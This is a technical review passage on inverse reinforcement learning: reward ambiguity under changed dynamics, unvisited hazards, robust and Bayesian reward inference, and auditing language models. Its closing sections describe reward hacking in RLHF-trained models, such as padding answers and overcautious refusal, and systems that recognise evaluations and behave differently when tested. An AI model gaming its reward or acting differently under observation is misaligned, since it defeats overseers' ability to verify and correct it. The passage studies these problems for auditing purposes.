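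On the slippery floor, moving right from the middle cell reaches the coffee machine with probability 0.8, so a reward of 1 for arriving has an expected value of 0.8. Let x be the inferred reward for arriving and y the inferred reward for slipping. Suppose the floor wears down until the robot slips 21% of the time instead of 20%, and we want a reward that makes the move look worth −10 there. It has to satisfy

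0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

0.79x + 0.21y = −10

The solution is x = 216.8 and y = −863.2. A solution exists for any target because the two sets of probabilities differ, and the same reasoning works for every state and action where the dynamics have changed.

Skalse and Abate add that if the environment changes in even a single state, two rewards that fit the old environment equally well can be as far apart in the new one as their measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

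A learner that favors rewards close to zero is very unlikely to choose 216.8 and −863.2, but this protects less when the change is large. If the robot slips 60% of the time in the new building, x = 1.7 and y = −2.8 are enough to give the move an inferred expected reward of −1.

The theorem requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, moving right is worth 0.8 however slippery the floor is, and no reward can be redistributed among the next states. Reward machines allow only some redistribution, because they attach rewards to the label of the next cell and several moves can lead to the same label. For example, adding 100 for "coffee" and subtracting 400 for "empty" leaves the average reward for moving right from the middle cell unchanged, but it lowers the average for moving away from the coffee machine by 300, which would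 change the demonstrator's behaviour.

Attaching rewards to actions causes a different problem. In the four-state chain, the action "right" moves the agent towards the goal and "left" moves it back. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a reward of 1 for choosing "right" in s2 give the same amount at every step, so no demonstration in the chain can distinguish them. Now suppose someone swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the agent back and "left" moves it forward.

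An agent retrained on the reward for reaching the goal learns to choose "left" three times, and its return from s0 is still 0.81. An agent retrained on the reward for "right" in s2 goes to s2, chooses "right", collects 1 and lands in s1, then returns to s2 and repeats this. The return from s2 for this loop is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, while stepping into the goal gives no reward, so the agent never reaches the goal.

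The value-shaped reward also fails if the learner attaches it to actions. "Left" has a penalty in every state and "right" has none, so after the swap the agent chooses "right" forever and stays at s0. If the learner attaches the same penalties to moves between states, the agent still reaches the goal, because they still penalise moving back.

Some rewards should be tied to actions rather than outcomes. A demonstrator who dislikes pulling a stiff lever has a preference about the action itself, and that preference should remain even if the lever does something else. Demonstrations from a single environment often can't show whether the demonstrator's preference is about the action or its outcome.

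### Nearly optimal is not always enough

Demonstrations from several environments can distinguish between such explanations, but a learner with limited data can still infer a badly wrong reward. In the two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the true reward is 1 for being in state 1, but both demonstrators are also nearly optimal under the opposite reward, −1 for being in state 1.

Suppose an agent uses the opposite reward in a third environment, where one action takes it from state 1 to state 0 and every other choice leads to state 1. With γ = 0.9, a random starting state and no noise in the agents' choices, an agent with the true reward would stay in state 1 and collect 9.5 on average. The agent with the opposite reward leaves state 1 whenever it can and collects 5, the lowest average of any policy in this environment.

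Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's remedy uses angles to measure how much the environments differ. If the angles are large enough for the accuracy of the fit, the inferred reward is guaranteed to lead to nearly optimal behaviour under any other dynamics. With a single demonstrator, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics, so it does not cover a change as large as swapping the controls in the chain.

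The single-demonstrator result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that no change is small enough to be safe, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude rewards that depend on the next state and limit how large rewards can be. Someone relying on their guarantee has to know that the true reward meets both conditions.

They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which every demonstrator is within ε of optimal. For K demonstrators, the number of steps grows as K²/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many steps. Each step also involves solving a reinforcement learning problem, which may require a lot of computation.

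### Hazards the demonstrator never meets

Careful demonstrators avoid hazards, so their behaviour reveals little about the hazards. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for an optimal demonstrator whose trajectories cover only some of the states. The reward in the unvisited states can be almost anything. The main requirement is that it must not make leaving the visited states worthwhile.

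Suppose a forklift driver always keeps to a marked lane on a loading dock. An inferred reward could give −100 for leaving the lane and then +50 for driving off the edge of the dock. With γ = 0.9, doing both is worth −100 + 0.9 × 50 = −55, so an agent with this reward keeps to the lane, as the driver does. But if the forklift skids out of the lane, the agent has already received the penalty, and it will drive off the edge unless going back to work is worth more than 50.

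A noisy-rational demonstrator eventually visits every state it can reach, but this may take a very long time. With β = 10, a demonstrator that passes a hazard whose reward is 1 lower than the safe option's enters it about once in 22,000 passes. If the reward is 2 lower, it enters about once in 490 million passes.

The learner therefore can't distinguish a bad hazard from a catastrophic one. Observing 1,000 passes without an accident shifts the odds in favour of a penalty of 1,000 over a penalty of 1 by a factor of only about 1.05. But the difference matters to an agent choosing whether to take a shortcut with a 1% risk of hitting the hazard, because the expected penalty is 0.01 if the hazard's penalty is 1 and 10 if it is 1,000.

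Hazards that depend on a sequence of events are harder to learn about, because the demonstrator has to produce the whole sequence. Once the state includes memory, the theorem on unvisited states applies to combinations of a place and a node of the reward machine. A demonstrator can visit every place and still miss most combinations. With 20 kinds of event, there are 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples of different events. This is why the forbidden block configuration was hard to learn about, even with a million demonstrations.

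The absence of a sequence can still be informative if the sequence would otherwise be common. Suppose a cleaner never uses bleach and ammonia in the same room because they form a toxic gas. If the cleaner uses each in half of the rooms, a cleaner indifferent to the combination would avoid it in 20 rooms only 0.3% of the time, so the learner has good evidence of a rule. If the cleaner uses each in one room out of 20, an indifferent cleaner would avoid the combination in 100 rooms 78% of the time. A learner that prefers small reward machines would then have little reason to add a node to record that bleach was used. Even in the first case, the learner can't tell from the cleaner's avoidance that the mixture can kill.

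### Choosing for the worst case

A learner can choose an action that works tolerably under all the rewards that fit the data, instead of committing to one reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this into a general method. The learner starts with the feasible reward set and a loss, which measures how badly a choice turns out if a particular reward is the true one. For training an agent in a new environment, the loss is the difference between the best possible return there and the agent's return. The learner then makes the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set.

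Skalse and colleagues' criterion determines whether the ambiguity can affect the result, while Lazzati and Metelli's largest loss measures by how much. If this loss is too high, the user knows to collect more data or avoid relying on the inferred reward.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates one kind of quantity, how much someone prefers one policy to another. It searches the feasible set for the largest and smallest possible values, M and m, and returns their midpoint, (M + m)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2.

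In the paper's example, a three-lane road has balls, squares and triangles on it, and a person called Alice values passing them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has six pieces of information about her preferences, including demonstrations and comparisons, and must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but any answer from −0.62 to 1.02 fits the information. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, along with its maximum possible error, 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fits could have given an error of 1.64. Because the range includes negative numbers, the six pieces of information don't establish which policy Alice prefers, and an ordinary IRL method would not have shown this.

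Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, Rob-ReL's error is, with high probability, at most a chosen amount above the smallest achievable worst-case error. Their bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the fifth power of the length of a run, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. The guarantee also requires the feasible set to contain the true reward, which it might not if the learner's model of how the demonstrator makes decisions is wrong.

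Minimizing the worst-case loss can mean choosing the less cautious option. Suppose a robot in a new building can take a familiar route worth 0.1 or one through an area that no demonstrator visited, which could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Compared with the better route, the familiar route could lose up to 0.9, while the unknown route could lose at most 0.1. The method therefore takes the unknown route nine times out of ten, which limits its expected loss to 0.09 whether that route is worth 0 or 1.

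If the unknown area could be worth as little as −100, the result reverses, and the method takes the unknown route less than 1% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli's theory assumes that every reward is between 0 and 1, but in practice someone would have to set such a limit for each hazard. The limit can't be learned from the demonstrations, because they don't show how bad an unvisited hazard is.

### Probabilities and hard limits

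A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of considering only the worst one. If it gives a 1% probability to a spill carrying a penalty of 1,000 and otherwise believes the spill is harmless, the average penalty is 10, so it will accept a detour that lowers its reward by up to 10 to avoid the spill. This avoids the extreme caution that worst-case reasoning can produce when the possible losses are large.

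The answer is only as reliable as the prior. If every demonstrator walked around a spill, the data barely change the odds between a moderate penalty and an extreme one, so the 1% mostly reflects what the designer believed beforehand. Tracking these probabilities for reward machines is also hard in practice, and Topper and colleagues' search returns only a single machine.

Another approach is to infer hard limits separately from preferences. The agent must then respect those limits whatever reward it pursues, however large. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, using demonstrators with different preferences. If demonstrators who want different things all avoid the same place, they are more likely to be following a shared rule than to all dislike that place.

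The method sorts the trajectories into groups by expectation-maximisation and fits a maximum-entropy reward to each group. It then takes the states that no demonstrator visited and forbids the one whose removal most increases the probability of the demonstrations, repeating this step until the improvement falls below a threshold.

A test on a 6-by-6 grid used ten trajectories from a demonstrator that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several safe tiles that neither demonstrator had visited.

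Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because forbidding an unvisited state only removes alternatives that the demonstrators didn't choose, so it can never make the demonstrations less likely. If a third of all runs would normally cross a tile, forbidding it makes 20 runs that avoid it about 3,300 times as likely. For a tile that 1% of runs would cross, the factor is only 1.2, and whether that is enough to forbid the tile depends on the threshold.

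A false limit usually reduces performance, which may be acceptable for the sake of safety, but it could be dangerous if the forbidden tile is on the way to an emergency exit. The method can also miss a necessary limit, because it never considers forbidding a state that a demonstrator has visited. If one careless person crosses a dangerous tile, the method will never forbid that tile. Each limit also applies to a single state, so a rule against using ammonia after bleach would require the state to record whether bleach has already been used.

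### Auditing language models

IRL could also help people judge what an AI system is pursuing. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write longer answers when length raises the score. An auditor who can see only a language model's answers might use IRL to work out what the training taught it to pursue.

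Researchers have tested this idea by training models on a known reward and trying to recover it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of features from inside the original model, to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. On test sentences, the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

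These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers gave the method sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it didn't have to identify toxicity as the relevant feature. Training also hardly changed the larger model, which produced toxic text for 23.7% of test prompts before training and 22.2% after. A reward with 89% accuracy could therefore reflect the difference between the two kinds of sentence more than any objective the model had learned.

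Joselowitz and colleagues also compared rewards from 60 stages of the fitting process. Eight of these rewards performed about equally well but scored sentences differently, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a new application. The variety is less helpful to an auditor, who needs to know which reward describes the existing model.

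Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They pair short texts written by a model before and after training and assume the later text is usually better. They process the data in five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. When the training target was low toxicity, the inferred reward was higher for the later text in 75% of pairs for a one-billion-parameter model and 77% for an eight-billion-parameter model. When the target was helpfulness, the figure was 73% for both models.

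They then retrained the original one-billion-parameter model on the inferred toxicity reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward.

Accuracy did not reveal this failure. The reward inferred from a single round was correct on 76% of pairs, slightly more than the reward inferred from all five. The probability distribution was much wider after one round, so an auditor who checked the uncertainty would have had reason for caution. But a narrow distribution shows only that the data determine the weights of the assumed features. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple to describe complex behaviour.

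They also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the uncertainty would reveal them. Using uncertainty to detect the affected texts scored 0.86–0.88, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55–0.58. The comparison is weak because a toxicity classifier is not designed to detect harmless keywords, but the test does show that the uncertainty responds to unfamiliar text. *Learning from Failures* (2025) proposes a related refinement that gives more weight to pairs the inferred reward gets wrong or barely separates.

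Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, report the closest match to known rewards. Their method shows a network one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, and trains it to pick out the trained model's answer. If π_E is the trained model's policy and π₀ the original model's, the score that best does this is

R(x,τ) = log(π_E(τ|x)/π₀(τ|x)) + a constant for each prompt x

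where τ is a complete answer. Treating the answer as a single action removes the usual confusion between immediate rewards and the value of future states. Under the assumed model of training, only the scale and one free number per prompt remain undetermined.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model with five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards agreed about which of two answers was better in 84–88% of cases, and their top 10% of answers overlapped by 89–93%. They then trained the original model on the inferred reward, and a judge model chose its answers over those of the first trained model 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

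They also split the inferred reward into thousands of features to find the ones behind reward hacking. In a model that had learned to write long answers, these features included needless restatement and padding. The part of the reward from these features identified hacked answers with a score of 0.86–0.91 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. When Beigi and colleagues penalised such features while retraining a model that had become overcautious, it refused 8% of harmless requests, down from 23%, and slightly more of the harmful ones.

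The diagnosis needs roughly 100 to 500 examples already identified as hacking. Beigi and colleagues accept that this limits its use for unanticipated kinds of hacking. They also don't claim to recover the exact reward used in training, only one that explains how the model's behaviour changed.

### Could an audit support a safety judgement?

A developer could use these results to check whether training pushed a model towards a known flaw, such as padding, or to choose which answers a person should review. Concluding that a model is safe would require much more evidence.

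High average agreement is weak evidence of accuracy in rare cases. If one comparison in 1,000 involves a dangerous answer, an inferred reward could get every such comparison wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The known rewards in these experiments concern common qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, so the reported figures don't measure performance on rare dangers.

Comparing a model with its earlier version also hides anything the two share. In Beigi and colleagues' formula, if both models are equally likely to give a dangerous answer, the ratio is 1 and the answer gets no extra reward or penalty. An auditor would need a different comparison to find a flaw that predates this stage of training.

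Treating each answer as one action doesn't work for an agent that acts over many steps. The auditor must again separate immediate rewards from future ones, and may also have to infer the agent's memory. None of these experiments tries to recover a reward that depends on a sequence of earlier actions.

A system might also behave differently when somebody is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual conditions for identifying a reward fail when an agent can recognise evaluations and the auditor has only a limited number of interactions with it. The theorem on unvisited states suggests one reason. If the agent can recognise a test, its state includes whether it is being tested, and the auditor collects demonstrations only from states in which it is. These leave the reward in all other states almost unconstrained, however many tests of the same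 kind the auditor runs. The auditor would need to observe the agent in ordinary use, or in tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use.
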